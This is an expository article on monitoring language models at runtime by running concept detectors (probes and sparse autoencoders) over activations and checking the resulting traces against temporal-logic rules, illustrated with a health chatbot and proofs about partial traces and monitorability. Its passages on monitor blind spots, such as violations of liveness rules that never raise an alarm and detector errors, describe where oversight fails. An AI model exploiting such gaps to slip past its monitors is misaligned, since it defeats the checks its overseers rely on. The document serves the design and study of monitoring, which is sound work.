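# Temporal Logic Monitors over Concept Detectors Inside Language Models

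## Concept detectors, traces and temporal logic

A temporal logic monitor is a program that checks, step by step as another system runs, whether the order of events obeys a written rule. The rule might forbid an event, or allow it only after some other event. Engineers have used such monitors on ordinary software for more than twenty years. A newer idea is to monitor the internal activity of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Small classifiers called concept detectors read the model's internal numbers as it writes, and each reports whether one concept, such as making a threat, is present. The monitor checks the sequence of reports against the rule and can stop the model when the sequence breaks it.

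Whether this works depends partly on the rules, since some are logically impossible to decide from an unfinished output, and partly on how reliable the detectors are.

### From activations to scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers), called an activation, for each token. The model turns the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so its activations for each token contain about 131,000 numbers, which nobody can interpret directly.

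A linear probe boils one vector down to one score. The formula, as it appears in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), is

s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The product w · h is large when h points the same way as w. Training a probe therefore means finding a direction that separates the activations of texts with the concept from those of texts without it.

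Most of the work in building a probe goes into the training examples. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept they had GPT-4o write thousands of pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair copied the sentence structure of a passage from an old book, but only one contained the concept. The matching structure is meant to keep the probe from telling the two apart by style. In one pair, the text with ambition has a man announcing that he aims for a million followers, and the text without it has a woman posting that her followers need to see something. Accuracy stayed good even when the researchers compressed the activations so far that a probe had fewer than 80 weights. Running many probes this small beside a model takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026)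 reports that Google has already put probes into production deployments of its Gemini models.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran their probes word by word over 32-sentence stories in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs contained the concept. They counted the concept as present when the score was above 0.5. In the ambition story they plot, the score rises above 0.5 at the ambitious words and falls again afterwards. A monitor needs this behaviour, but the model was reading these stories, not writing them.

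A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that gives a different kind of score. It represents an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, then tries to rebuild the activation from those features alone. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a set of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each feature starts as a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant, much like a probe before the sigmoid. If the result exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, the feature keeps its value, and otherwise it becomes zero. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of active features. For one model, the SAEs had roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

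But nobody chooses what SAE features stand for. To find one for refusals, He and colleagues fed the model a refusal and looked for features that fired often and strongly on its tokens. Abdelwahab and colleagues think this lack of control rules SAEs out where trust matters. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), whose system *GAVEL* checks logical rules over concept detectors, likewise object that an SAE may never find the concept a policy needs. A developer whose rule mentions payment needs a payment detector, so a probe trained on labelled examples looks like the safer choice. An SAE feature would work equally well if someone found a good one.

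### From scores to a trace

A threshold turns a detector's score into a statement that is true or false, as the logic requires. For a concept c with score s and threshold θ, the atomic proposition c is true at step t exactly when s(t) > θ. The SAEs of He and colleagues have a built-in threshold, so the proposition is "this feature is not zero". Choosing θ well is a separate problem that requires measurements.

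Under this definition, a formula about payment is strictly a formula about the payment detector's output, which is less than the proposition's name suggests. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* can both be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, a sentence promising never to ask for money might set off a payment detector.

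Suppose a company runs a health chatbot and has four detectors:

- **danger**: the user seems at risk
- **help**: the model offers help
- **disclose**: the model says it is an AI
- **pay**: the model asks for payment

At each step, any number of the four propositions can be true, including none. Overlap is common in practice. Rozenfeld and colleagues found tokens with more than one active concept in 54% of the malicious dialogues they detected. Each step therefore yields one of 2⁴ = 16 possible subsets of the propositions, or one of 2^K with K detectors. The sequence of these subsets is the trace, which is the monitor's only input.

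Suppose a user tells the chatbot that he fell, hit his head and feels dizzy. The table shows the model's reply, with one sentence per step. A step could also be a single token, and the choice affects the detectors' output, but sentences are easier to follow.

| Step | The model writes | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank you for writing. | none |
| 2 | I am an AI system, not a doctor. | disclose |
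| 3 | Dizziness after a blow to the head can mean a bleed. | danger |
| 4 | You could be at risk, so let me find the nearest emergency room. | danger, help |
| 5 | I can also give you the number for an ambulance. | help |
| 6 | A full written report takes about a minute. | none |
| 7 | It costs $20, so please enter your card details. | pay |
| 8 | The report will arrive as a PDF. | none |

### Linear temporal logic

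Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, adds time to propositional logic. Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ (not φ), φ ∧ ψ (both), X φ and φ U ψ. The other operators, including "or" (∨) and "if… then" (→), are shorthand for combinations of these.

A formula is true or false at a particular step of an infinite trace. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the standard definitions, which come to this:

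- An atomic proposition is true at step i if it belongs to the subset at step i.
- X φ ("next") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") means that φ is true now or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always") means that φ is true now and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.
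- φ W ψ ("weak until") is like U, except that ψ need never come, provided φ then stays true forever. It abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

The chatbot's reply has only eight steps. To turn it into an infinite trace, assume for now that nothing of interest follows, so that all four propositions stay false from step 9 on. Then every formula has a definite value:

| Formula | At step | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
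| X disclose | 1 | true | disclose is true at step 2 |
| F pay | 1 | true | pay is true at step 7 |
| G ¬pay | 1 | false | pay is true at step 7 |
| G ¬pay | 8 | true | no payment request follows |
| danger U help | 3 | true | danger is true at step 3, help at step 4 |
| ¬pay U disclose | 8 | false | disclose never becomes true again |
| ¬pay W disclose | 8 | true | disclose never comes, but neither does pay |

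Three rules that the company might want come out as follows.

*The model must not ask for payment before it has said that it is an AI.* This rule is written ¬pay W disclose and evaluated at step 1. It uses weak until (W) because strong until (U) would require the disclosure to happen eventually, so a chatbot that never asked for payment would still break the rule if it never said that it is an AI. The reply satisfies the formula because the disclosure comes at step 2.

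*Whenever the user seems at risk, the model offers help, then or later.* This is G(danger → F help). Danger is true at steps 3 and 4, and help is true at step 4, so F help is true at both steps and the reply satisfies this rule too.

*Once the user has seemed at risk, the model never asks for payment.* This is G(danger → G ¬pay), and step 7 violates it.

### Looking backwards

The operators so far look ahead, which is awkward for a program that has only seen the past. Past-time LTL turns them around. In the definitions of *Reelay* (2026), a monitoring tool, "once φ" is true now if φ is true at this step or was true at any earlier one. The formula "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has held from then on. On the chatbot's reply:

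| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once danger | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬pay since disclose | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Two of the three rules have exact past-time versions. The rule about disclosure becomes G(pay → once disclose), and the rule about payment after danger becomes G(pay → ¬once danger). At each step the monitor evaluates the part in brackets and raises an alarm the first time it is false. The rule about help is harder to convert because the offer it requires may come at a later step.

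Such monitors need very little memory or computation. Havelund and Rosu observed in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* that a past-time formula can be computed "looking only one step backwards". The new value of "once danger" is true if danger is true now or the old value was true. The new value of "¬pay since disclose" is true if disclose is true now, or if pay is false now and the old value was true. So the monitor keeps one bit for each temporal operator and discards the rest of the trace. Its memory use stays constant as the output gets longer, and its running time grows linearly. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes the same storage for operators without time limits, while operators such as "within the last ten seconds" need more. These results hold wherever the propositions come from, whether thresholded probe scores or events in a Java program.

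### Why write a formula at all

A simpler way to build a safety monitor from activations is to run many harmful texts through the model and train one classifier to recognise them. Rozenfeld and colleagues criticise such classifiers as imprecise, and give the example of a hate speech detector that also flags harmless talk about ethnic cultures. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) supports their criticism. On an independent set of prompts, probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

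A single classifier is also hard to change. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) implements one fixed policy for one model, and the paper leaves for future work a way for users to describe a new behaviour without training a new probe. If the policy is a formula, some changes only require editing it. Suppose the company decides to allow payment requests as long as the model has offered help first. It replaces G(danger → G ¬pay) with G(danger → (¬pay W help)) and keeps all four detectors unchanged. The reply about the head injury, which broke the old rule, satisfies the new one.

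The formula also shows why an alarm was raised. When the old rule fails at step 7, a reviewer can see that danger at step 3 and pay at step 7 together caused the failure, and can reread those two sentences. The reviewer would learn much less from a score of 0.93 for "harmful".

These advantages have limits. Editing a rule replaces retraining only if a detector already exists for every concept in the new rule. A broad classifier may also catch some harm that a formula misses because nobody thought to write it down. The precision that Rozenfeld and colleagues hope for also depends on the detectors. If a pay detector fires on promises never to charge money, the payment rule will misfire too.

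The case for *temporal* formulas is narrower. GAVEL's rules combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not" over a window of tokens, which in the experiments is usually the whole conversation. A rule that requires both danger and pay therefore fires whether a chatbot quotes its fee and later notices an emergency, or notices the emergency and then asks for a card number, though only the second breaks the company's rule.

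### Checking one run instead of all of them

Runtime verification is the field that studies monitors of this kind. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. The paper defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and gives a verdict. A monitor can read the trace online, while the system runs, or offline, from a recording.

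Model checking, the older alternative, takes a mathematical model of the system and establishes that *every* possible run satisfies the property. This result is much stronger, but it requires an accurate model and far more computation, because the number of states to explore explodes with the size of the system. Runtime verification checks only whether the observed run obeys the rule, so it works on a black box but guarantees nothing about future runs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes the two as complementary and shows how offline analysis can help build the monitors that later run online.

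There is little alternative to runtime monitoring for language models. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that their internal reasoning is too opaque for formal verification before deployment to be practical, which makes them natural candidates for monitoring. Ferrando assumes, however, that a monitor has access only to the outputs and a few signals such as probabilities. Concept detectors add information about the model's internal state, but this information is less reliable than the text. A monitor that reads text has the exact words the model produced, whereas one that reads detectors depends at every step on a trained classifier, which can be wrong.

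An alarm is also more useful before the card number is shared than after. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that captures activations for each token and layer while a model serves live requests. Some of its probes run as part of generation and can abort a request before the next token. Others run separately, so a slow probe loses data instead of delaying the reply.

The trace also gives a monitor less information about the system than it may seem to. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart warn in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that an observed state usually holds only a few variables of interest, so seeing the same one twice does not show that the system has looped. Steps 1 and 6 of the chatbot's reply both give the empty subset, but the model's activations at those steps are quite different, and so is what it does next.

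The monitor also has no information about later steps. At step 6 the reply has not yet broken the rule against asking for payment after danger, but it does so in the next sentence, so a verdict of "true" at step 6 would be wrong. Bauer and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict, "undecided", for as long as the rest of the run could either satisfy or break the rule.

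## Proofs about partial traces: verdicts while the output is unfinished

The verdict "undecided" belongs to three-valued LTL, or LTL3. Bauer and colleagues keep the formulas of LTL and their meaning, and add a rule for giving verdicts on a prefix, the part of a trace seen so far. For a formula φ and a prefix u, the verdict is

- true if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- false if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
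- undecided otherwise.

A continuation is any infinite sequence of subsets of the propositions. With the chatbot's four detectors, each further step can be any of the 16 subsets, including ones the model would never produce. The verdict therefore does not depend on what the model is likely to write. If the reply has reached "please enter your card", a reader knows a request for payment is coming, but "never ask for payment" stays undecided until the pay detector fires.

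Here are the verdicts on the reply about the head injury, one sentence per step:

| After step | True at this step | G ¬pay | F help | ¬pay W disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no text yet) | | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | none | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | disclose | undecided | undecided | true |
| 3 | danger | undecided | undecided | true |
| 4 | danger, help | undecided | true | true |
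| 5 | help | undecided | true | true |
| 6 | none | undecided | true | true |
| 7 | pay | false | true | true |
| 8 | none | false | true | true |

After step 1, ¬pay W disclose is undecided, because the next sentence might disclose or ask for payment. At step 2 the disclosure comes with no payment request before it, which makes the rule true, and the request at step 7 doesn't change that. G ¬pay could never have become true, because a payment request always remains possible, and F help could never have become false. G(danger → F help), the rule that help must follow danger, is not in the table because it stays undecided however long the reply runs.

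### Why true and false are final

If the verdict after step 7 is false, no infinite continuation of steps 1 to 7 satisfies the formula. Any continuation of steps 1 to 8 becomes a continuation of steps 1 to 7 when step 8 is put in front of it, so the verdict after step 8 is also false. The same argument works for true. Once a verdict is true or false, the monitor can stop evaluating that formula.

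It also follows that every violation visible in a finite prefix has a first step at which "false" is correct. A monitor that follows the definition must give that verdict at that step and no later. Bauer and colleagues count this promptness among the main advantages of LTL3.

The argument requires that the labels of earlier steps never change. With one token per step, a standard language model meets this condition because the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change an earlier score. If each step is a sentence instead, the monitor must wait until the sentence ends before fixing its label.

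Final verdicts can also make a detector's error permanent. If the pay detector fires wrongly on a single token, G ¬pay becomes false, and nothing the model writes afterwards can reverse that verdict.

### Combining the verdicts on the parts

In ordinary logic, a truth table gives the value of "φ or ψ" from the values of φ and ψ. LTL3 has no such table, as shown by an example adapted from Amjad and colleagues. Before the chatbot has written anything, the verdict on F help ∨ F ¬help is true, because help will be either true or false at the first step, so every continuation satisfies the formula. But F help and F ¬help are each undecided on their own, since help may turn out to be false at every step or true at every step.

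In F help ∨ F pay, both parts are again undecided, but the whole is undecided too, because both concepts may stay absent forever. A disjunction of two undecided parts is therefore true in the earlier case and undecided in this one.

A monitor that checks rules separately and then combines the verdicts can raise a real alarm late. Suppose two teams at the company each add a rule. G(pay → X help) requires an offer of help in the sentence after a payment request, and G(pay → X ¬help) forbids one there. After a request at step 7, each rule on its own is undecided, but their conjunction is already false because step 8 must break one of them. The monitor doesn't raise its alarm until step 8.

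Bauer and colleagues concluded that nobody could define LTL3 part by part, in the way that LTL itself is defined. Amjad and colleagues accept this for verdicts but get around it by giving each formula two sets of traces. The true-set contains every trace, finite or infinite, that is enough to establish the formula, and the false-set contains every trace that is enough to refute it. The finite members are the formula's definitive prefixes. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, an earlier version of the work, set out the rules for building the sets:

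| Formula | True-set | False-set |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | the false-set of φ | the true-set of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the intersection of the two true-sets | the definitive union of the two false-sets |
| φ ∨ ψ | the definitive union of the two true-sets | the intersection of the two false-sets |
| X φ | traces that, without their first step, are in the true-set of φ | traces that, without their first step, are in the false-set of φ |

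The sets for "until" come from applying these operations over and over, one step of the trace at a time.

The definitive union can decide some disjunctions that a truth table cannot. It consists of the ordinary union of two sets, plus every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. The true-set of F help contains the traces with help at some step, and the true-set of F ¬help contains those with at least one step without help. Together they cover every trace except the empty one. All infinite continuations of the empty trace are in the union, so the definitive union adds it, and the verdict before the first token is correctly true. For F help ∨ F pay, an infinite trace with neither help nor pay at any step lies in neither set, so the empty trace stays out and the verdict is undecided.

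Amjad and colleagues prove that these sets give exactly the verdicts of the original definition. They also prove that the infinite traces in a set determine its finite ones, so LTL3 is LTL presented differently. On this view, "undecided" is the absence of a verdict, not a third truth value. The proofs, including those about monitorability, take up more than 2,900 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. Because the sets are infinite, the rules define the verdicts but give no way to compute them.

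### Treating the text so far as finished

LTL3 assumes that the trace goes on forever, but a chatbot's reply ends when the model produces an end-of-text token and the software stops generating. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) make the same objection for business processes, where every case eventually closes, in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*. They use LTLf, which has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on a finite trace that is treated as complete. The operators keep their meanings but apply only to the steps of that trace, so G φ is true if φ is true from the current step to the last one.

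The formula X φ requires a next step, so it is false at the last step whatever φ is, and ¬X φ and X ¬φ are no longer equivalent. LTLf therefore has a second operator, "weak next", which is always true at the last step. A reply that ends on a payment request breaks the rule G(pay → X help), but passes if weak next replaces X.

Padding the reply with empty steps forever gives the same results as LTLf for the company's rules, but not for every formula. For example, if the reply ends on an offer of help, F G help is true in LTLf but false on the padded trace.

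LTLf suits finished replies but can give misleading verdicts on unfinished ones. For example, G(danger → F help) is true after step 2, false after step 3 because danger has appeared without help, and true again after step 4, when the model offers to find an emergency room. A monitor that stopped the model at the first "false" would prevent that offer.

*Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) formally defines the four-valued semantics, which combines the two logics. It gives the same verdict as LTL3 when that verdict is true or false. When LTL3 gives undecided, the four-valued verdict is "presumably true" if the prefix would satisfy the formula as a complete trace, and "presumably false" if it would not. De Giacomo and colleagues use the same four verdicts, but call them permanent and temporary satisfaction and violation, and consider finite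 continuations instead of infinite ones.

To see how they differ, we can treat each token as a step and stop the chatbot midway through its fourth sentence, at "You could be at risk, so let me". The danger detector has fired, but the help detector has not. We can then suppose that the reply ends after the sixth sentence, before any payment request.

| Rule | Moment | LTL3 | LTLf | Four-valued, finite traces |
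|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬pay | mid-sentence | undecided | true | presumably true |
| F help | mid-sentence | undecided | false | presumably false |
| G(danger → F help) | mid-sentence | undecided | false | presumably false |
| G ¬pay | end-of-text token | undecided | true | true |
| F help | end-of-text token | true | true | true |
| G(danger → F help) | end-of-text token | undecided | true | true |

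At the end-of-text token, LTL3 still leaves two rules undecided, because formally the trace can always continue forever. The definition in *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* also uses infinite continuations, so its verdicts on those two rules would remain "presumably true". In *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014), no continuations remain once the execution is over, so the monitor evaluates the complete trace. For a chatbot, the end-of-text token can signal that the execution is over. However, the token ends only one turn, so the monitor can evaluate a rule about the whole conversation this way only after the conversation ends.

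The four verdicts call for different responses. A verdict of "false" justifies stopping the model at once, but "presumably false" in mid-sentence does not, because the model may still do what the rule requires. If the verdict is still "presumably false" when the model produces the end-of-text token, the software can hold back the reply or have the model continue.

But presumptive verdicts can be arbitrary. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off, and the formula G F on, which means "the light is on infinitely often". The presumptive verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last step. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with requests that a system must eventually grant. In one trace, the system grants the first request after two steps and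 never grants the second. In the other, it grants every request after two steps, but the trace ends just as a new request arrives. The four-valued semantics gives "presumably false" for both.

Bartocci and colleagues therefore compare the current wait with the earlier ones. Their method predicts a violation in the first trace and satisfaction in the second. It needs past waits to learn from, and a chatbot's reply with a single moment of danger has none.

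### Rewriting the formula after each step

A monitor cannot examine infinitely many continuations, so it needs a way to update its verdict from one step to the next. One method, formula progression, rewrites the formula at every step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Write φ′ for the result of rewriting φ. Then:

- An atomic proposition becomes true or false, depending on the current step.
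- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), and W works the same way.

For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites the parts and leaves the connective in place. Take the rule against payment requests after danger, G(danger → G ¬pay), and call it R:

| Step | True propositions | Formula for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | none, then disclose | R |
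| 3 | danger | G ¬pay ∧ R |
| 4 | danger, help | G ¬pay ∧ G ¬pay ∧ R, which simplifies to G ¬pay ∧ R |
| 5, 6 | help, then none | G ¬pay ∧ R |
| 7 | pay | false |

The formula at each step is a readable list of the model's remaining obligations. For the rule about help, step 3 adds F help to the list and step 4 removes it.

The repetition at step 4 shows why the monitor has to simplify the formula, which can otherwise grow exponentially. Amjad and colleagues cite two tools whose developers found that simplifying at every step keeps formulas manageable in most practical cases, along with a warning that bad cases remain.

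Simplification also affects which verdicts the monitor finds. Amjad and colleagues prove that a prefix establishes a formula exactly when the rewritten formula is equivalent to true, and refutes it exactly when the rewritten formula is equivalent to false. These equivalences can be hard to detect. For example, X help ∨ X ¬help is true of every infinite trace, but a simplifier that applies only the rules of propositional logic treats X help and X ¬help as unrelated, so it doesn't reduce the formula to true until the next step.

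Bartocci and colleagues note that computing the exact LTL3 verdict is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also describe a polynomial-time approximation that combines verdicts part by part. It may return "undecided" where the exact verdict is true or false, but they prove that its true and false verdicts are always correct. A monitor that uses it can therefore raise an alarm late, but never raises one that the exact verdict wouldn't justify.

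### Compiling the formula into an automaton

The second method does the hard work before the model starts writing. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, goes through the construction that Bauer and colleagues introduced:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for φ and one for ¬φ. A Büchi automaton is a finite set of states with arrows between them. It accepts an infinite trace if some path for that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often.
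2. For each state, check whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace from there, and mark the state if it does.
3. Use the marked states as the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite prefixes. The first automaton now accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the second when some continuation violates φ.
4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each prefix leads to a single state. The new states are sets of old ones.
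5. Run the two side by side. If the first rejects the prefix, the verdict is false. If the second rejects it, the verdict is true. If both accept, the verdict is undecided.
6. Merge states that behave identically, which gives the smallest possible deterministic monitor.

For ¬pay W disclose, the resulting monitor has only three states, one for each verdict. It starts in "undecided". Of the 16 possible subsets, the eight that contain disclose lead to "true", the four that contain pay but not disclose lead to "false", and the other four keep the monitor in "undecided". "True" and "false" have no outgoing transitions because those verdicts are final.

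*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the automaton can grow exponentially in two steps. In the worst case, the Büchi automaton is exponentially larger than the formula, and the deterministic automaton is exponentially larger than the Büchi automaton. A formula of length n can therefore lead to on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. At n = 5, this expression is about 4.3 billion.

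Formulas that people write usually produce monitors much smaller than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a well-known collection of specifications from software practice, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. If an automaton is too large, a monitor can store the nondeterministic version and compute the current set of states at each token. This avoids the second exponential increase in the stored automaton's size but takes more computation per token.

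### Updating one bit per past-time operator

Past-time formulas need neither rewriting nor a large automaton, because one stored bit per operator is enough. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, make one detail of "φ since ψ" explicit: φ must be true at every step after the one where ψ was true, but not at that step itself. As a recurrence, the update for "since" is therefore

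S(i) = ψ(i) ∨ (φ(i) ∧ S(i − 1)), with S(0) = false.

The recurrence can keep track of whether the chatbot still owes the user help. Let "owed" stand for ¬help since (danger ∧ ¬help). The recurrence becomes

owed(i) = (danger(i) ∧ ¬help(i)) ∨ (¬help(i) ∧ owed(i − 1)).

| Step | danger | help | danger ∧ ¬help | Old value of owed | New value of owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
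| 2 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | no |

The second ¬help matters at step 4. The simpler formula "¬help since danger" would be true there, because danger is true at that step, even though the model offers help in the same sentence.

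This one bit, owed, is used to check two of the company's rules. A finished reply satisfies G(danger → F help) in LTLf exactly when owed is false at the last step. Before the last step, owed gives the presumptive verdict in the same way. The relaxed payment rule, G(danger → (¬pay W help)), fails at the first step where pay and owed are both true. The head injury reply doesn't break this rule, because owed is false again by the time the model asks for $20.

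Adding a deadline takes little extra memory. Hublet and colleagues give the example of a system that must notify a user within 30 days of processing data. Their monitor stores the current time and the time at which the oldest unanswered obligation began. A monitor could use the same method to require the chatbot to offer help within 20 tokens of detecting danger. Other time limits take more memory. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, an operator that looks back at most b steps may have to store about b/2 separate intervals, or 50 for a window of 100 tokens.

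The monitor in the same work merges identical subformulas from different rules, so it evaluates each only once per step. On a laptop processor, it checked 30 past-time formulas over a million steps in 0.8 seconds, or 0.8 microseconds per step for all 30 together. By comparison, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 10,000 microseconds per token. The traces were synthetic, and the measurement covers only the time spent evaluating the formulas, not the time needed to capture activations and run detectors.

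| Method | Memory while running | Work per token | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula progression | the current formula, which can grow exponentially | rewriting and simplifying the formula | weak simplification delays verdicts |
| Automaton | the current state and a transition table | one table lookup | up to doubly exponentially many states |
| Past-time update | one bit per operator without a time limit | one update per subformula | the rule needs a past-time form |

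For the chatbot's rules, the past-time update is the obvious choice.

Such a small memory causes trouble if the company edits a rule mid-conversation. The monitor for the strict rule, G(pay → ¬once danger), stores only whether danger has ever occurred. The relaxed rule depends on whether help came afterwards, which the old monitor did not store. Hublet and colleagues study when a monitor can switch to a new policy using only its stored state. For past-time LTL, this question is decidable but again PSPACE-complete. The company could avoid the problem by logging the trace, which takes four bits per token with four detectors, and running the new monitor over the log.

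### What plain LTL cannot count

LTL can count occurrences up to a small fixed number. For example, F(pay ∧ X F pay) means that pay is true at two or more steps. But if each token is a step, a single payment request may set off the detector on several tokens and satisfy the formula.

LTLf cannot express some simple patterns. De Giacomo and colleagues note that it is as expressive as first-order logic over finite traces, which makes it less expressive than regular expressions. The standard example of the difference involves even and odd positions. If each step is one reply, no LTL formula over disclose alone can require the chatbot to repeat that it is an AI in every second reply while leaving the others free. They use an extension called LDLf, which adds regular expressions and can state such a rule. LDLf has the same computational complexity as LTLf.

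Rates are a more practical problem for detectors. A company might tolerate an occasional threat score above the threshold but want an alarm when the detector fires on at least 30 of the last 100 tokens. LTL has no operator for this. Because the window is fixed, a formula could list every way of choosing 30 positions out of 100, but there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways. Even regular expressions can't express a rate over the whole output, such as "more than a tenth of all tokens so far", because the monitor would need a counter that can grow without limit.

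Ordinary code can do this counting outside the logic. A buffer of 100 bits and a running total are enough to compute the windowed rate, and the code can add the result to the trace as a new atomic proposition, "threat rate at least 30%". The formula can then specify what must happen before or after the rate reaches 30%.

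## Proofs about monitorability: which constraints can be decided

The LTL3 monitor never reached a verdict on G(danger → F help), the rule that help must follow danger, even though the chatbot offered help in the next sentence. No algorithm could have reached one, because no finite prefix can settle this formula. Whether a formula has this problem depends only on the formula and on which subsets of the propositions can occur, so a company can check its rules before training any detectors.

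### Safety, guarantee and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished requirements that something bad never happens from requirements that something good eventually happens. Amjad and colleagues give precise versions of this distinction for properties. A property is a set of infinite traces, such as all the traces that satisfy a given formula.

- In a **safety property**, every trace that violates the property has a finite prefix after which no continuation satisfies it. G ¬pay is an example, because the first payment request breaks it for good.
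- In a **guarantee property**, every trace that satisfies the property has a finite prefix after which every continuation satisfies it. F help is an example, because one offer of help is enough.
- In a **liveness property**, every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. G F disclose, which requires the model to say again and again that it is an AI, is an example, because the model could always start doing so now.

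A monitor can catch every violation of a safety property. It can never give the verdict "false" on a liveness property, but it can sometimes give the verdict "true". For example, F help is a liveness property because help can always still come. It is also a guarantee property, so a monitor can confirm it once help occurs.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of infinite traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P. S is a safety property because any trace outside it has a prefix with no continuation in P, and therefore none in S. Now let L contain all of P and every trace outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in it. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations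 lie outside S, so they are in L. Both S and L contain P, and any trace in both must be in P, so P is their intersection. Amjad and colleagues prove the theorem by splitting each property into a guarantee property and one that no finite prefix can confirm, then taking complements.

The formula ¬pay U disclose requires the model to disclose that it is an AI and not to ask for payment before then. It is equivalent to (¬pay W disclose) ∧ F disclose. A monitor can catch every violation of the safety part, ¬pay W disclose, but it can never catch a violation of F disclose, so a model that neither discloses nor asks for payment violates the original formula without triggering an alarm.

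The violations of P that a monitor can catch are exactly the violations of S. For G(danger → F help), every prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies the formula, so S contains all traces and a monitor can't catch any violations.

### Several definitions of monitorable

According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), Pnueli and Zaks call a formula monitorable after a prefix u if some finite continuation of u leads to the verdict "true" or "false", so the same formula can be monitorable after one prefix but not after another. Bauer and colleagues require this condition to hold after *every* finite prefix, which is the usual meaning of "monitorable". They call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation of it leads to a verdict, so a monitorable formula has no ugly prefixes. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) notes that this stricter definition gives a single answer for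 each property, but that some properties which fail it are still useful to monitor. A third definition, weak monitorability, covers those by requiring only that at least one prefix leads to a verdict.

Amjad and colleagues arrange these definitions and several others in a hierarchy and prove that the classes differ. The examples below adapt theirs to the chatbot.

| Class | Condition | Example outside the stricter classes |
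|---|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | every infinite trace gets a verdict | X disclose |
| Safety | every violating trace gets "false" | G ¬pay |
| Guarantee | every satisfying trace gets "true" | F help |
| Obligation | any combination of safety and guarantee properties by "and" and "or" | F pay → F disclose |
| Monitorable | after every prefix, a verdict is still possible | F disclose ∨ G F help |
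| Weakly monitorable | at least one prefix gets a verdict | X disclose ∨ G F help |
| Not even weakly monitorable | no prefix gets a verdict | G F help |

Each class down to "weakly monitorable" contains the ones above it, except that neither safety nor guarantee contains the other. A property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property.

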